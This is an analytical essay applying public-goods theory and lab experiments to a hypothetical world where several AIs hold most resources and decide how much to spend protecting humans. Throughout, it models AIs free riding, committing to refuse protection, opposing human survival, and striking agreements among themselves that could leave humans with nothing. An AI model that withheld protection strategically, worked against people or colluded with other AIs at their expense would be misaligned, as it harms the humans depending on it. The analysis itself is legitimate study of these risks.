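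A reserve also has to act in time. In the model, B responds at once, but a real AI would have to notice that A has stopped giving and move resources to where humans need them, and a few months without food would be too long. If A wants the land that humans live on, B has to replace A's gifts and also hold off an AI with eighteen times B's power.

Finally, B is useful as a reserve only if it keeps caring when A stops, which is less likely if the two were trained similarly. A weaker AI trained differently by another developer could be a better reserve than a stronger one that is nearly a copy of A.

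## The neutrality result and how the spread of power changes provision

AIs might gain or lose resources through trade, theft or war. Under some conditions, this wouldn't change how much humans get, even if the resources passed to an AI that cared more about humans. Warr (1983) proved the equivalent result for people in *The Private Provision of a Public Good Is Independent of the Distribution of Income*. When income moves between people, total provision of the public good stays exactly the same, as long as everyone who gains or loses was already giving and nobody loses more than they gave. Economists had previously expected provision to change when income moved between those who give away much of any extra income and those who give away little.

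### The theorem and its proof

In the opening example with A's concern at 2%, A gives 0.41 of its 60 units, and B, with a concern of 4%, gives 0.81 of its 30. If B takes 0.3 units from A, A's contribution falls to 0.11 and B's rises to 1.11, so provision is still 1.22, although the resources went to an AI that cares twice as much.

The reason is that the two AIs can get back to where they were if B adds the 0.3 units to its gift and A cuts its own by 0.3. Each AI then keeps as much as it did before, and humans receive the same total. Neither AI wanted to change anything in that position before, and the shift in resources hasn't given them a reason to.

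Bergstrom and his co-authors took their starting point from Warr's paper and extended the result. They also showed that larger transfers change who contributes, and provision with it. The review by Faias and colleagues contains a short proof. As before, a contributor's income includes the others' gifts, which makes it $w_i + G_{-i}$, and a higher income makes it want more provision. For each level of provision $G$ there is therefore only one income at which it would choose that level. Call this income $\varphi_i(G)$. In equilibrium, every contributor satisfies

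$$w_i + G_{-i} = \varphi_i(G)$$

The next step is to add this up over all $k$ contributors. Each gift appears in the equation of every contributor except the one who gave it, so it counts $k-1$ times:

$$\sum w_i + (k-1)G = \sum \varphi_i(G)$$

The equation contains only the contributors' total holdings, so the same $G$ solves it after a transfer among them. Each contributor still keeps $\varphi_i(G) - G$ for itself, so its gift must rise or fall by exactly what it gained or lost. With Cobb–Douglas preferences, $\varphi_i(G) = G/c_i$, and the equation becomes the formula used earlier to find the contributors.

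The proof doesn't require the actors to have the same preferences. Concern still matters, because it determines $\varphi_i$. Provision goes up if a contributor comes to care more, but not if it takes a little power from another contributor.

An odd consequence, which Faias and colleagues point out, is that a contributor benefits as much from another contributor's extra dollar as from an extra dollar of its own. Two AIs that both support humans would therefore have no reason to fight over a small amount of land. *Income Redistribution and Public Good Provision* reports that group totals in the laboratory fit the theorem, though individuals adjusted their gifts by less than it predicts.

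### Transfers that do change provision

C gives nothing in this example, so it can't give less when it loses resources. If A or B takes a little from C, the contributors' total resources grow and provision rises by the same amount, whichever of the two gains them.

A transfer between A and B also changes provision if it is larger than the loser's gift. If B takes 10 units from A instead of 0.3, A stops giving and B gives 4% of its 40 units, so provision rises from 1.22 to 1.6. If A takes 10 units from B, B stops giving and A gives 2% of its 70 units, so provision rises to 1.4. Humans gain in both cases because one AI has more to give and the other's gift was small.

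Transfers between two AIs that give nothing usually have no effect. In the example where A has 900 units and a concern of 1%, while B and C have 50 units each, humans would still get 9 units if B took 25 from C. But B cares ten times as much as A, and it starts to give once it has more than 81 units. If B took everything C had, it would give 10 units and A would give nothing. A would still have nine times B's power, but a small change in A's concern would no longer affect provision.

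The theorem also depends on assumptions that might not fit AIs:

- Every contributor must get the same protection from a unit of resources. If B can protect humans more cheaply than A, moving resources from A to B raises provision.
- Contributors must care only about how much humans get, and not about having given it. If the AIs give fixed shares of what they have, every unit that moves from a 1% giver to a 4% giver adds 0.03 units.
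- They must ignore how their gifts change the prices of other things, as the research summarised in *Voluntary Contributions to a Public Good* showed. A household can safely ignore this. An AI with 60% of all resources could hardly fail to notice that its gifts made energy dearer.

Warr's proof covers a single public good. If the AIs pay for several, such as food and defence, Faias and colleagues report that neutrality still holds when some contributor links the others. Suppose A pays only for food, C pays only for defence and B pays for both. If A loses a unit to C, A spends less on food, B moves a unit from defence to food, and C replaces B's lost spending on defence. Without B to link A and C, humans would get less food and more defence.

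### With weak concern, neutrality covers almost nothing

The neutral range is narrow when the AIs care only a little. It covers only transfers in which no contributor loses more than its gift, so the total transferred cannot exceed the total given, and AIs that care only a little make small gifts.

To see how narrow, divide 1,000 units between two AIs that care equally.

| Split of 1,000 units | Provision at 1% concern | Provision at 50% concern |
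|---|---|---|
| 500 / 500 | 5.03 | 333 |
| 502 / 498 | 5.03 | 333 |
| 600 / 400 | 6 | 333 |
| 900 / 100 | 9 | 450 |
| 1,000 / 0 | 10 | 500 |

At 1% concern, when power is split evenly, each AI gives about 2.5 units to protection and keeps about 497.5. Neutrality holds only while each AI has more than 497.5 units, a range about 5 units wide, or 0.5% of the total. Outside that range, the more powerful AI provides all the protection, and the amount rises in proportion to its power. At 50% concern, neutrality holds as long as each AI has between about 333 and 667 units.

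So the theorem holds for AIs that care only slightly, but we learn little about them from it. They are also indifferent about which of them gets richer only within the range, so two AIs with a 600/400 split would have the usual reasons to fight over land.

A compulsory levy can be neutral too. If an authority took 2 units from each of two equal AIs and spent them on humans, each AI would cut its voluntary gift by 2 and humans would still get 5.03. Andreoni and Kanbur (2007), in *Twenty surprising years of BBV*, count this among the surprises in the work of Bergstrom and his co-authors. But a levy of 5 units each is more than the AIs were giving, so they can't fully offset it by cutting their gifts, and humans get 10. When the AIs' concern for humans is weak, they give little voluntarily, so even a small levy can exceed their gifts and increase what humans get.

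### Many small AIs

Dividing the same 1,000 units among more AIs reduces provision sharply. A single AI with all 1,000 units and a concern of 1% would provide 10. If 100 AIs with the same concern had 10 units each, they would together provide about 0.10, which is what each would spend alone, because each relies on the other 99.

Provision depends on how much the largest AI has rather than on how many AIs there are. If one AI had 500 units and a thousand others shared the rest, humans would get 5 units, almost the same as with two equal AIs. This agrees with the earlier result that the largest isolation purchase nearly determines provision when concern is small.

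A hundredfold drop in provision would not necessarily kill anyone. If preserving the Earth takes only a billionth of all resources, then 0.10 units is still 100,000 times what humans need. The 1,000 units would have to be split among about ten million equal AIs before provision fell to the level humans need. Splitting the resources is dangerous if protecting humans takes a much larger share, or if there are billions of AIs and each one decides for itself.

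Andreoni studied what happens when a group grows and the new members bring their own resources. *Altruism, Free Riding, and Crowding Out of Private Charity*, a textbook account of his argument, starts with $N$ people who have the same preferences but different wealth. As before, all who give keep the same amount. If that amount is $w^*$, provision is

$$G = \sum_{w_i > w^*} (w_i - w^*)$$

Provision, $G$, and $w^*$ rise together, since people who see more provision want to keep more for themselves. But $w^*$ can't exceed the wealth of the richest person, so $G$ is bounded however many people there are. The average gift, $G/N$, therefore shrinks towards zero as $N$ grows. That can happen only if $w^*$ rises towards the richest person's wealth, which leaves hardly anyone above it.

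The same thing happens when each AI has a concern of 1% and their resources are evenly spaced, up to 100 units for the richest.

| Number of AIs | Total resources | AIs that give | Share that gives | Provision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5,050 | 1 | 1% | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 50,050 | 5 | 0.5% | 1.01 |
| 10,000 | 500,050 | 14 | 0.14% | 1.01 |

The AIs' total resources grow about a hundredfold from the first row to the last, but humans get only about 1% more. Adding AIs that are no richer than the richest existing one does almost nothing for humans.

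*Differentiated Public Goods* (Chung 2024) lists the facts about charity that led Andreoni to doubt the model. Over 85% of American households gave to charity, including many poor ones, and an extra dollar of government spending reduced private gifts by only 5 to 28 cents, whereas the model predicts nearly a dollar. One explanation is that people enjoy giving for its own sake, which may or may not be true of an AI.

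Chung proposes an explanation that doesn't require anyone to enjoy giving. Charity consists of many public goods, and people care about different ones. Someone who cares most about animals can't leave animal welfare to a neighbour who gives only to the environment. In Chung's model, free riding drives each person's share of giving towards zero in a "homogeneous megacity", where more and more people share each favourite cause, but a lasting share of people give in a "pluralistic society", where the number of causes grows along with the population.

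AIs that valued different parts of human life might likewise rely on one another less. One might pay for medicine because no other AI cared much about it, while another paid for wild land. A million copies of one AI would be more like the megacity, unless they acted as a bloc. But variety is also risky if humans need all of these things to survive, because each AI that specialises in one of them becomes indispensable.

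### Whether the AIs themselves gain from inequality

Concentrating resources in a caring AI helps humans, and it might also be better for the AIs. De Meza, Itaya and Myles (1997), in *In praise of inequality*, showed that if people have the same preferences and all of them give, they are equally well off even when their incomes differ. They then proved that total welfare can rise when incomes are made so unequal that only the rich give.

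Ley explains why. Suppose the poorer of two AIs has just stopped giving, so it still values a unit of provision as much as a unit it keeps for itself. If it hands a little more to the richer AI, the richer AI spends a fraction of this on the public good and keeps the rest. The richer AI gains the full value of what it receives. The poorer one loses the same amount minus the fraction spent on the public good, so the gain is larger than the loss.

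For a sole contributor with Cobb–Douglas preferences, that fraction equals its concern. At 50% concern, the poorer AI loses half as much as the richer one gains, while at 1% it loses 99% as much. If welfare is the sum of the two AIs' payoffs, the best split of 1,000 units is 750/250 at 50% concern and 505/495 at 1%. Two AIs with 1% concern would therefore gain almost nothing from inequality, and humans would get 5.05 units instead of 5.03. Humans do best when one AI has all 1,000 units.

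The case for inequality also has critics, even where concern is strong. Ley notes that it fails if one judges a group by how its worst-off member fares. *Why Praise Inequality?* (Dasgupta 2009) showed that it can break down when the public good is impure, meaning that those who pay for it also get some private benefit. *Should Income Inequality be Praised?* (Itaya and Mizushima 2016) found that with several public goods, making incomes more equal can raise welfare when they are already close. It also found that making the poor poorer achieves nothing if the rich care about the poor and were already supporting them, because the rich make up the loss. *Does Equal Income Maximize Social Welfare When Multiple Pure Public Goods Are Privately Provided?* (Itaya, Mizushima and Myles 2025) found peaks in welfare both at unequal incomes and around equal ones.

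All these papers measure the welfare of the actors who might contribute. If those actors are AIs, human welfare counts only so far as the AIs value it. A distribution of power could be best for the AIs and still leave humans with half of what they might have had.

AIs that contribute nothing to a public good may sometimes want to give resources to one that does contribute. Cornes and Sandler (2000), in *Pareto-Improving Redistribution and Pure Public Goods*, showed that such transfers can benefit everyone, including the givers. This is more likely when there are many non-contributors, they value the good highly, and contributors spend much of any extra income on it. Faias and colleagues illustrate this with three people, only one of whom contributes. The other two each give that person a dollar. If the resulting extra spending on the public good is worth more than a dollar to each giver,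 all three gain.

With three slightly caring AIs, B and C can't gain by giving resources to A. If each gives A one unit, A spends 1% of the two units on humans and keeps the rest. That adds 0.02 units of protection, which can't be worth a whole unit to B or C, because an AI that contributes nothing values a unit of protection at less than a unit of its own resources. More than 100 non-contributors would have to make the transfer for each of them to gain. If 200 did, each almost as rich as the contributor and each giving one unit, protection would rise by two units, which each would value at nearly two units of its own resources. But each would do better if the other 199 made the transfer without it.

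A transfer tied to protecting humans would need far fewer AIs. When A has 900 units and provides 9, all three AIs would gain from one more unit of protection if A contributed 0.4 of it, B 0.5 and C 0.1. They would need some way to make A keep to the agreement.

### Power has to go to an AI that cares

The apparent case for concentrating power in the table of splits between two AIs depends on the assumption that both AIs care. Suppose A has a concern of 1% and B has none. With 500 units each, A provides 5 units to humans. If A ends up with everything, humans get 10, and if B does, they get nothing. When nobody can tell which AI will win, concentration leaves the average at 5 units but replaces a certain 5 with even odds of 10 or nothing.

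An uneven split gives humans more while the larger AI cares about them, but much less if it stops. If both AIs care at first and one then stops, provision under an even split falls only from 5.03 to 5, because the other AI makes up nearly all of the loss. Under a 900/100 split, provision falls from 9 to 1 if the larger AI stops.

Whether that is a good trade depends on how much humans need. Suppose each AI independently has a 10% chance of caring at all, and each one that cares has a concern of 1%.

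| Equal AIs sharing 1,000 units | Chance that at least one cares | Provision if at least one does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10 |
| 10 | 65% | about 1 |
| 100 | over 99.9% | about 0.1 |

Humans are safest when power is divided among as many AIs as possible, so long as one caring AI could still meet their needs alone. If humans need 0.05 units, they are almost certain to survive among 100 AIs but have a 10% chance under one. If they need 0.5, ten AIs are better than one or 100, and twenty would be better still. If they need 5, the best division is between two equal AIs, which gives humans a 19% chance.

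If similar training meant that either all the AIs cared or none did, the chance would be 10% in every row, and dividing power would only reduce what humans got if the AIs did care.

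## When a willing and able AI still does not pay

A caring AI that could meet humans' needs by itself may still leave them unmet. The voluntary-contribution model rules this out by assuming that nobody can commit in advance, that every unit of protection helps, that no AI works against humans, and that each AI knows what the others have and want. Dropping any of these assumptions changes who contributes, and sometimes whether anyone does.

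### When an AI can refuse first

When A has 900 units and a concern of 1%, and B has 50 units and a concern of 10%, A gives 9 units and B gives nothing. A would prefer B to give instead. But A's refusal to give, like Q's threat to build no settlements, would be credible only if A made it irreversible before B decided, perhaps by committing all its resources to its own projects.

Varian worked out what happens when one actor can do this, starting with the case where every unit an actor keeps is worth the same to it. Suppose $G$ units of protection are worth $a_1 \ln G$ to the AI that chooses first and $a_2 \ln G$ to the one that chooses second. If each were the only provider, the first would provide $a_1$ units and the second $a_2$. The first AI cares more about protection, so $a_1$ is larger than $a_2$.

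The second AI sees the first one's gift and tops it up to $a_2$. If the first AI gives less than $a_2$, its gift only replaces what the second would have given. It therefore has two sensible options. It can give nothing, which leaves $a_2$ units of protection and a payoff of $a_1 \ln a_2$. Or it can provide all $a_1$ units itself, for a payoff of $a_1 \ln a_1 - a_1$. Paying is better when

$$a_1 \ln a_1 - a_1 > a_1 \ln a_2$$

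Dividing by $a_1$ and rearranging gives

$$\frac{a_2}{a_1} < \frac{1}{e} \approx 0.37$$

The first AI, A, provides protection only if the second, B, values it less than about 37% as much as A does. If A's valuation is 9 and B's is 5, the ratio is 56%, so A refuses and B provides 5 units instead of the 9 A would have provided. Humans would be better off if B's valuation were only 3, because B would then provide too little for A to rely on, and A would provide all 9 units.

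A also refuses under the Cobb–Douglas preferences of the earlier examples, where richer AIs contribute more. When both AIs choose at the same time, A starts to contribute once its concern passes about 0.55%. If A can refuse first, it gives nothing until its concern reaches about 1.5%, and then provision jumps from 5 units to 13.5. In that case, raising the most powerful AI's concern from 0.55% to just under 1.5% makes no difference to humans. Varian proved that letting one actor choose first never raises provision, however strong these income effects are.

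Humans lose nothing if B commits first, because A then provides all 9 units, as it would have done anyway. Varian also found that the actor that cares less would always bid more for the right to go first. Here B would bid up to 7.9 units and A only 3.7, since B has a more generous partner to free ride on. An auction for the first move would therefore help humans, but if the ability to commit comes with power, A will have it without bidding.

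The neutrality result is also less secure here. Kerschbamer and Puppe (2001) showed in *Sequential contributions to public goods* that when one of two actors chooses first, moving income between them can change how much of the public good they provide.

People don't exploit the first move as fully as the theory predicts. In *Sequential versus Simultaneous Contributions to Public Goods*, Gächter, Nosenzo and colleagues (2009) had pairs of people play Varian's game. Total gifts were lower when one person chose first, as Varian predicted. But some second movers punished a small first gift by giving less than was best for themselves, so first movers gave more than predicted and gained no advantage. B's willingness to punish A in this way would benefit humans only if A knew about it beforehand. Otherwise A would refuse, B would retaliate, and humans would get less than 5 units.

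Refusing is also less attractive to an AI that values giving for its own sake. Andreoni (1990) showed in *Impure altruism and donations to public goods* that such donors keep giving when others give, because someone else's gift is not a full substitute for their own. An AI that cares only about how humans fare has no such reason to keep contributing when others do.

### Paying part of another AI's bill

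An AI that can commit to refusing can probably also commit to subsidising another AI's contribution. Suppose two AIs would each provide 8 units of protection if acting alone, but currently provide 4 each. The first promises to cover 1% of whatever the second spends. Protection is now slightly cheaper for the second AI, so it wants 8.08 units and provides them all. The first AI's own contribution falls from 4 units to 0.08. Varian found that each actor gains by subsidising the other, even though it pays the whole subsidy itself.

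Both AIs have the same reason to make an offer, so the offers rise. In Varian's model, both actors name a subsidy rate and then choose their gifts. In the only equilibrium, they provide the amount that is best for them jointly. With valuations of 9 and 5, another unit of protection is worth $9/G + 5/G$ to the two AIs combined, which equals its cost of 1 when $G$ is 14. A pays nine-fourteenths of the total cost and B pays the rest.

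| What the AIs can do | A pays | B pays | Humans get | A's payoff | B's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose gifts at the same time | 9 | 0 | 9 | 10.8 | 11.0 |
| A can refuse first | 0 | 5 | 5 | 14.5 | 3.0 |
| Subsidise each other | 9 | 5 | 14 | 14.8 | 8.2 |

The payoffs leave out the resources each AI starts with. A does slightly better with subsidies than by refusing, so it has no reason to refuse if both options are open. With subsidies, B does much better than when A refuses, but worse than when A pays for everything. B would therefore prefer that neither AI could make binding offers, unless it expected A to refuse.

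Subsidies work only if the AIs can't break their promises and can check the spending. With three or more AIs, free riding can also return, because each would like another to offer the subsidy.

### When survival is all or nothing

So far, we have assumed that every unit of protection does humans some good. But protection could be a threshold good, which is worth nothing until spending reaches a minimum, just as half a dam holds back no water. If several AIs could each pay for all of it, each might wait for another to do so.

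Sociologists call this a volunteer's dilemma. Everyone benefits if at least one player acts, and each player would rather act than have nobody act. In *Cooperation in an Asymmetric Volunteer's Dilemma Game*, Diekmann (1993) studied the version in which some players give up less by acting than others do. One of his examples was Olson's privileged groups with two or more privileged members.

Suppose human survival is worth 100 to both A and B. A would lose 10 by saving humans, and B would lose 50. The game has two Nash equilibria in which exactly one AI acts, but it gives them no basis for choosing between the two. It also has a *mixed* equilibrium, in which each acts with some probability.

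An AI will leave its choice to chance only if acting and abstaining are worth the same to it. B gets 50 by acting. If A abstains with probability $q_A$, B gets $100(1 - q_A)$ on average by abstaining, which equals 50 when $q_A$ is 0.5. A gets 90 by acting and $100(1 - q_B)$ on average by abstaining, which are equal when $q_B$ is 0.1. So A, which gives up only 10 by acting, abstains half the time, while B, which gives up 50, abstains a tenth of the time. In 5% of cases neither acts and humans die, even though either AI would have saved them if the other had not been there.

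Each AI's chance of abstaining depends on the *other* AI's ratio of cost to benefit. If A came to value human survival at 200 instead of 100, A would still abstain half the time. B would abstain 5% of the time instead of 10%, because a smaller risk of disaster would now be enough to make A act. The chance that humans die would halve, but only because B would act more often.

Adding more willing AIs makes matters worse in this equilibrium. If $N$ AIs all have the same ratio of cost to benefit, $r$, the chance that none of them acts is

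$$r^{N/(N-1)}$$

When the cost is a tenth of the benefit, the chance that nobody acts is 1% with two AIs and nearly 8% with ten, and it approaches 10% as the number grows. Diekmann also considered a group of five in which each player's benefit is 100, and the cost is 40 for one stronger player and 50 for the others. The stronger player abstains 99% of the time and the weaker ones 80%, so nobody acts in about 40% of cases.

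Diekmann doubted that people would follow the mixed equilibrium. If three people saw someone drowning and only one could swim, it would make the swimmer the least likely to jump in. The economist Thomas Schelling argued that people who can't communicate look for a solution that stands out, and here the obvious one is for the strongest to act. John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten's theory of how players choose among equilibria predicts the same outcome, and the results of Diekmann's experiment were closer to that prediction than to the mixed equilibrium. If AIs reasoned this way, A would always act and humans would survive. But A and B would both have to recognise that A is stronger, which is harder if their costs are similar or secret.

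How long the benefits last can also determine who acts. *Toilet Cleaning and Department Chairing* (Bilodeau and Slivinski, 1994) models players who can wait as long as they like before volunteering. Any of them could end up doing the job if the benefits last forever, but if the benefits end at some date, each player has a last moment when acting is still worthwhile.

Suppose AIs A and B expect to benefit from human survival for 100 years and discount the future at 5% a year. A's benefit is ten times its cost, and B's is twice its cost. A would be willing to pay until about 2 years before the 100 years end, and B until about 14 years before. After B's deadline, A knows that nobody else will pay, so it pays. B foresees this and would rather wait for A than pay shortly before its own deadline. A foresees that too, so it pays earlier. The same reasoning works back to the present, so A pays at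 once.

Bilodeau and Slivinski found that this holds however distant the end date is. Other things being equal, the player that acts is the one that benefits most relative to what it gives up, or the one that expects to benefit for longest. Greater power therefore makes an AI the likely one to act only if it means the AI gives up less to provide protection or values that protection more.

### When another AI works against humans

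*On the Private Provision of Contentious Public Characteristics* (Cornes and Rübbelke, 2012) models actors who can reduce a public good as well as add to it. In Sweden, for instance, many people value wolves but reindeer herders want fewer, and both groups can affect the wolf population.

Suppose A wants humans to have 9 units of protection and another AI, D, wants them to have none. Either AI can use one unit of resources to add or remove one unit of protection, and each values every unit of resources it keeps equally. A adds protection whenever there are fewer than 9 units, and D removes it whenever there are more than zero. No level suits both, so they keep raising their spending until at least one has no resources left.

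| A's power | D's power | A spends | D spends | Humans get |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 40 | 49 | 40 | 9 |
| 45 | 40 | 45 | 40 | 5 |
| 40 | 60 | 40 | 40 | 0 |

If A cared twice as much and wanted 18 units, humans would get 18 in the first row, but nothing would change in the other two. A's concern matters only when A has power left after cancelling everything D can do. Without D, A could have provided 9 units in every row.

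D can cancel A's protection with less power than A has if destroying protection takes fewer resources than building it. If A needs one unit of resources to build a unit of protection and D needs half a unit to remove it, 30 units of D's resources will cancel 60 of A's. The outcome therefore depends on each side's resources divided by the amount it needs to build or remove one unit of protection.

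An AI that was free riding may also have to contribute. Suppose A has 40 units to spend on protecting humans, and D has 60 to spend against it. B has 30 and wants humans to have 5 units of protection. A and D spend everything, so B spends 25 to bring protection up to 5. D is the most powerful of the three but can't overcome the other two together. When one AI opposes protection, the combined power of those that want humans to live can matter more than the power of any one of them.

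This is an extreme case, because most actors would stop before using up their last unit of resources. Cornes and Rübbelke assume that actors become less willing to give up resources as they have fewer left, and show that there is a single equilibrium under this assumption. However, weak concern does not guarantee that conflicts will use few resources.

Suppose A and D disagree about 10 units of land, of which humans hold 5. A values the land that humans hold, and D values the rest. Both have Cobb–Douglas preferences with a weight of 1% on land, and either can shift a unit of land by spending a unit of resources. With 500 units of resources each, they both spend 5 and keep 495, and humans still hold 5 units of land. If each AI's resources grow to 1,000, both spend 505 and still keep 495. Humans still hold 5 units, but the conflict uses just over half of all resources.

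Cornes and Rübbelke prove that whenever two active opponents have the same cost per unit and gain equal resources, all the growth goes into the conflict. Otherwise, the outcome shifts in favour of the side whose resources grow more relative to its costs. A race for power between A and D could therefore decide how humans fare even if neither AI's concern changed.

Both AIs would gain from a truce. Ansink and Weikard (2023), in *Agreeing on public goods or bads*, compare the situation to a room where some people turn up the heating while others open the windows. In their two-player example, one player wants to raise the level of the good by 1 and the other wants to lower it by 1. Each puts in enough effort to cancel the other's, so the level doesn't move. If both stopped, the level would be the same and their losses would be halved.

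Ansink and Weikard find that when players can sign binding agreements and compensate one another, two players can always sustain an agreement, and larger groups can sustain one that includes everybody unless their members want nearly the same thing. Members who disagree more save more by not fighting. Such an agreement is better for the AIs than for humans, because it sets whatever level is best for its members overall. If D wanted to be rid of humans strongly enough, an agreement between the AIs could leave humans with nothing.

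### When the AIs do not know how much the others care

An AI may not know how powerful the others are, what resources they would have to give up to protect humans, or how much they care about humans. Barbieri and Malueg (2016), in *Private Information in the BBV Model of Public Goods*, point out that economists know much less about such cases than about those where contributors have this information about each other. They report that Gradstein, Nitzan and Slutsky found examples in 1994 where neutrality fails because people don't know what others are willing to pay.

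Barbieri and Malueg instead assumed that each actor's income is hidden from the others. There is still only one equilibrium, but redistributing income can raise or lower provision even if the same actors keep contributing. A levy spent on the public good can reduce voluntary gifts by less than the amount it raises, by the same amount or by more. If it reduces them by more, forcing the AIs to contribute would leave humans with less of the public good than before.

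A powerful AI may also pay because it doesn't know how much others care. Suppose A's valuation is 9, and A can refuse first but doesn't know whether B's valuation is 5 or 1. If A refuses, its payoff is 14.5 if B's valuation is 5 and zero if it is 1. If A pays for all 9 units, its payoff is 10.8 either way. A should therefore refuse only if it is at least 74% sure that B's valuation is 5. Otherwise A should pay, and humans get 9 units. They would get only 5 if A knew that B's valuation was 5, because A would then refuse.

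In *On sequential and simultaneous contributions under incomplete information* (2011), Bag and Roy found conditions under which people give more on average when they choose in turn than when they choose at the same time, the reverse of Varian's result. Early givers are more careful about free riding when they don't know how much later givers care.

Publicising gifts can therefore help or hurt. *Voluntary Contributions to a Public Good* finds that keeping gifts secret best limits free riding by those who care little, while revealing them as they arrive best limits free riding by those who care a lot.

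B can't solve the problem just by telling A how much it cares. An AI that hopes to free ride has a reason to claim that it cares very little, so A has no reason to believe what B says. *Should the Talk be Cheap in Contribution Games?* (Chang 2020) showed that such talk conveys no information in equilibrium when the good is public. AIs that could inspect one another's preferences directly might avoid this problem.

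When one AI has to volunteer, not knowing how much the others would lose by volunteering also causes delay. Bilodeau and Slivinski describe earlier work by Christopher Bliss and Barry Nalebuff in which each player knows only how much it would lose itself. Players who would lose more wait longer, so the one who would lose least eventually volunteers, but humans may have died by then.

If two AIs are fighting over whether humans live, hidden resources can prolong the fight. *Resource inequality in the war of attrition* finds that the richer player always fights, and that the poorer one also fights, to look rich, until its resources run out. So D might keep attacking humans' protection even if it was bound to lose.

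The problem is different when no AI can save humans alone. Battaglini and Palfrey (2024), in *Organizing for Collective Action*, studied groups of $n$ members in which at least $m$ must act and each member knows only its own cost of acting. As the group grows, the chance of success approaches certainty if $m$ grows more slowly than $n^{2/3}$, and zero if it grows faster. When a population grows from a thousand AIs to a million, $n^{2/3}$ rises from 100 to 10,000. If saving humans always took a tenth of the population, the number needed would rise from 100 to 100,000, and success would become unlikely as the population kept growing.

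A simple organisation can help even if it can't force anyone to act. It asks who is willing, picks just enough volunteers at random, and calls off the attempt if too few come forward. Nobody then contributes to a failed attempt, and each chosen volunteer knows that the attempt will fail without them. Battaglini and Palfrey found that this works nearly as well as any voluntary scheme could, and that it can be effective in groups of thousands. In much larger groups, the good gets provided in the same cases with or without the organisation. In the other cases, they conclude, only an authority that can compel its members could get it provided.

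## Laboratory experiments with unequal groups of people

Economists test predictions like these by paying people to play the games. Players receive tokens, decide how many to give to a shared account, and leave with cash that depends on what everyone did. In several experiments, one player was richer than the rest or gained more from the shared account. The richer player corresponds to the largest AI, and the player who gains more to an AI that would contribute even if no others did.

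### The standard experiment

Ashley, Ball and Eckel describe the usual design in *Motives for Giving*. Groups have 2 to 10 members, and each member divides an endowment between a private account and a group account. A dollar in the private account might return $1 to its owner, while a dollar in the group account might return $0.50 to every member. In a group of four, giving a dollar produces $2 in total but leaves the giver 50 cents worse off. The group earns the most if everyone gives everything, but a player who cares only about their own earnings will give nothing. Players repeat the game for a number of rounds.

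Most people in these experiments give something. Ashley and colleagues reanalysed two well-known experiments with a total of 164 players. Players gave an average of 36% of their endowments in one and 25% in the other, and giving fell by about three percentage points a round in both.

The players' reactions to one another matter more for the theory. An actor in the voluntary-contribution model cares about total provision, so it gives less when others give more. Ashley and colleagues found less support for this motive than for any other they considered. Players who had given more than the rest of their group tended to cut their next gift, while players who had given less reacted less strongly. This pattern fits people who dislike ending up behind others more than they dislike ending up ahead.

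AIs that behaved like this would be poor backups. In the model, B starts supporting humans when A stops. If B instead compared its giving with A's, it would see that it was giving more and cut back at the time humans most needed its support.

Experimenters set how much a token in the shared account is worth to each player, so they don't have to guess how much the players care about it. That makes these experiments a good test of whether given incentives produce the predicted pattern, but no guide to how much an AI would care about humans. Players also bring their own ideas of fairness, and they play for small sums, so they might be less willing to give up money to be fair if much more were at stake. Average earnings were €13.76, £12.69 and €14.42 in three of the experiments described below.

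### When one member gains by giving

Reuben and Riedl (2007), in *Public Goods Provision and Sanctioning in Privileged Groups*, recreated Olson's privileged group in the laboratory. At the University of Amsterdam, 81 players formed groups of three that stayed together for ten rounds, and each player received 20 tokens a round. In ordinary groups, every token given returned half a token to each member. In privileged groups, one member chosen at random got back 1.5 tokens for every token that anyone gave, while the other two still got half. That member earned the most by giving all 20 tokens, whatever the others did, while the other two earned the most by giving nothing.

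In some sessions, players could also punish each other after seeing the gifts, by spending one token to take three from another member.

| Average gift per round, in tokens | No punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary group, each member | 4.2 | 15.7 |
| Privileged group, keen member | 17.0 | 18.4 |
| Privileged group, each other member | 4.5 | 9.3 |
| Ordinary group, total out of 60 | 12.6 | 47.2 |
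| Privileged group, total out of 60 | 26.0 | 37.1 |

Without punishment, the result was close to Olson's prediction. Privileged groups gave about twice as much as ordinary ones, and the keen member supplied nearly two-thirds of the total. The other two members gave about as much as people in ordinary groups, so having a member who would give anyway did not make them give less. By the last round, the privileged groups' contributions had fallen to about 20 tokens in total, which is what the keen member would give alone.

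The theory does not explain why the keen member kept three tokens a round. In the group account, each of those tokens would have earned the keen member an extra half token and each of the others half a token. Keen members were apparently holding back to discipline the others. Reuben and Riedl found that they gave less after rounds in which the other two had given little, and gave more in the last round, when they could no longer influence anyone.

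These players carried out a mild version of Q's threat to build no settlements, even though doing so left them worse off. If a caring AI did the same, humans would lose protection while the AIs argued about which of them should provide it.

Punishment nearly quadrupled giving in the ordinary groups but raised it by less than half in the privileged ones. With punishment, the ordinary groups gave more than the privileged groups, although a gap of that size could be due to chance. All three members gave everything in 35.5% of rounds in ordinary groups, compared with 6.7% in privileged groups.

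Part of the reason is that keen members punished almost at random. They punished slightly more than other players did, but how much they punished someone depended little on how that person's gift compared with anyone else's. Punishment also had less effect. A player who gave nothing and was then punished raised the next gift about half as much in a privileged group as in an ordinary one.

Reuben and Riedl attribute this to disagreement among the members of a privileged group about what is fair. In an ordinary group, a large gift is plainly generous. When the giver profits from it, the others may see it as selfish, and matching it would put them even further behind. Early in the game, they even punished the member who profited from giving, apparently just for having the better position.

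The ability to punish also raised the keen member's earnings and lowered those of the other two. Without it, the other two earned 28.5 tokens a round, compared with 22.1 for players in ordinary groups, because the keen member made most of the contributions. When punishment was possible, their earnings fell to 24.2, about the same as in ordinary groups, while the keen member's rose from 42 to 52. A powerful AI that could penalise free riders might therefore benefit without getting much more protection for humans.

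### The total and who pays it

The keen member in that experiment gained from every token they contributed, so they had no reason to stop. A caring AI would more likely want a certain amount of protection and no more. Gächter and colleagues tested this case with 192 players in pairs. Each player had 17 tokens, and returns from the shared account shrank as it filled. Acting alone, one player would have contributed 15 tokens and the other only 6. In theory, the keener player contributes all 15 and the other contributes nothing.

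When the two players chose at the same time, the keener player gave 10.5 tokens on average and the other gave 3.8. The total of 14.3 is close to what the theory predicts, but the split is not, and only 4% of games produced exactly the predicted pair of gifts. The theory predicts that the keener player will earn much less than the other, 1,150 points against 1,555, but the players earned almost the same, 1,289 and 1,311.

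The total matters more to humans than who contributes it, so this is fairly encouraging for the model. The more even split would also help them, since some protection would remain if one of the two AIs withdrew.

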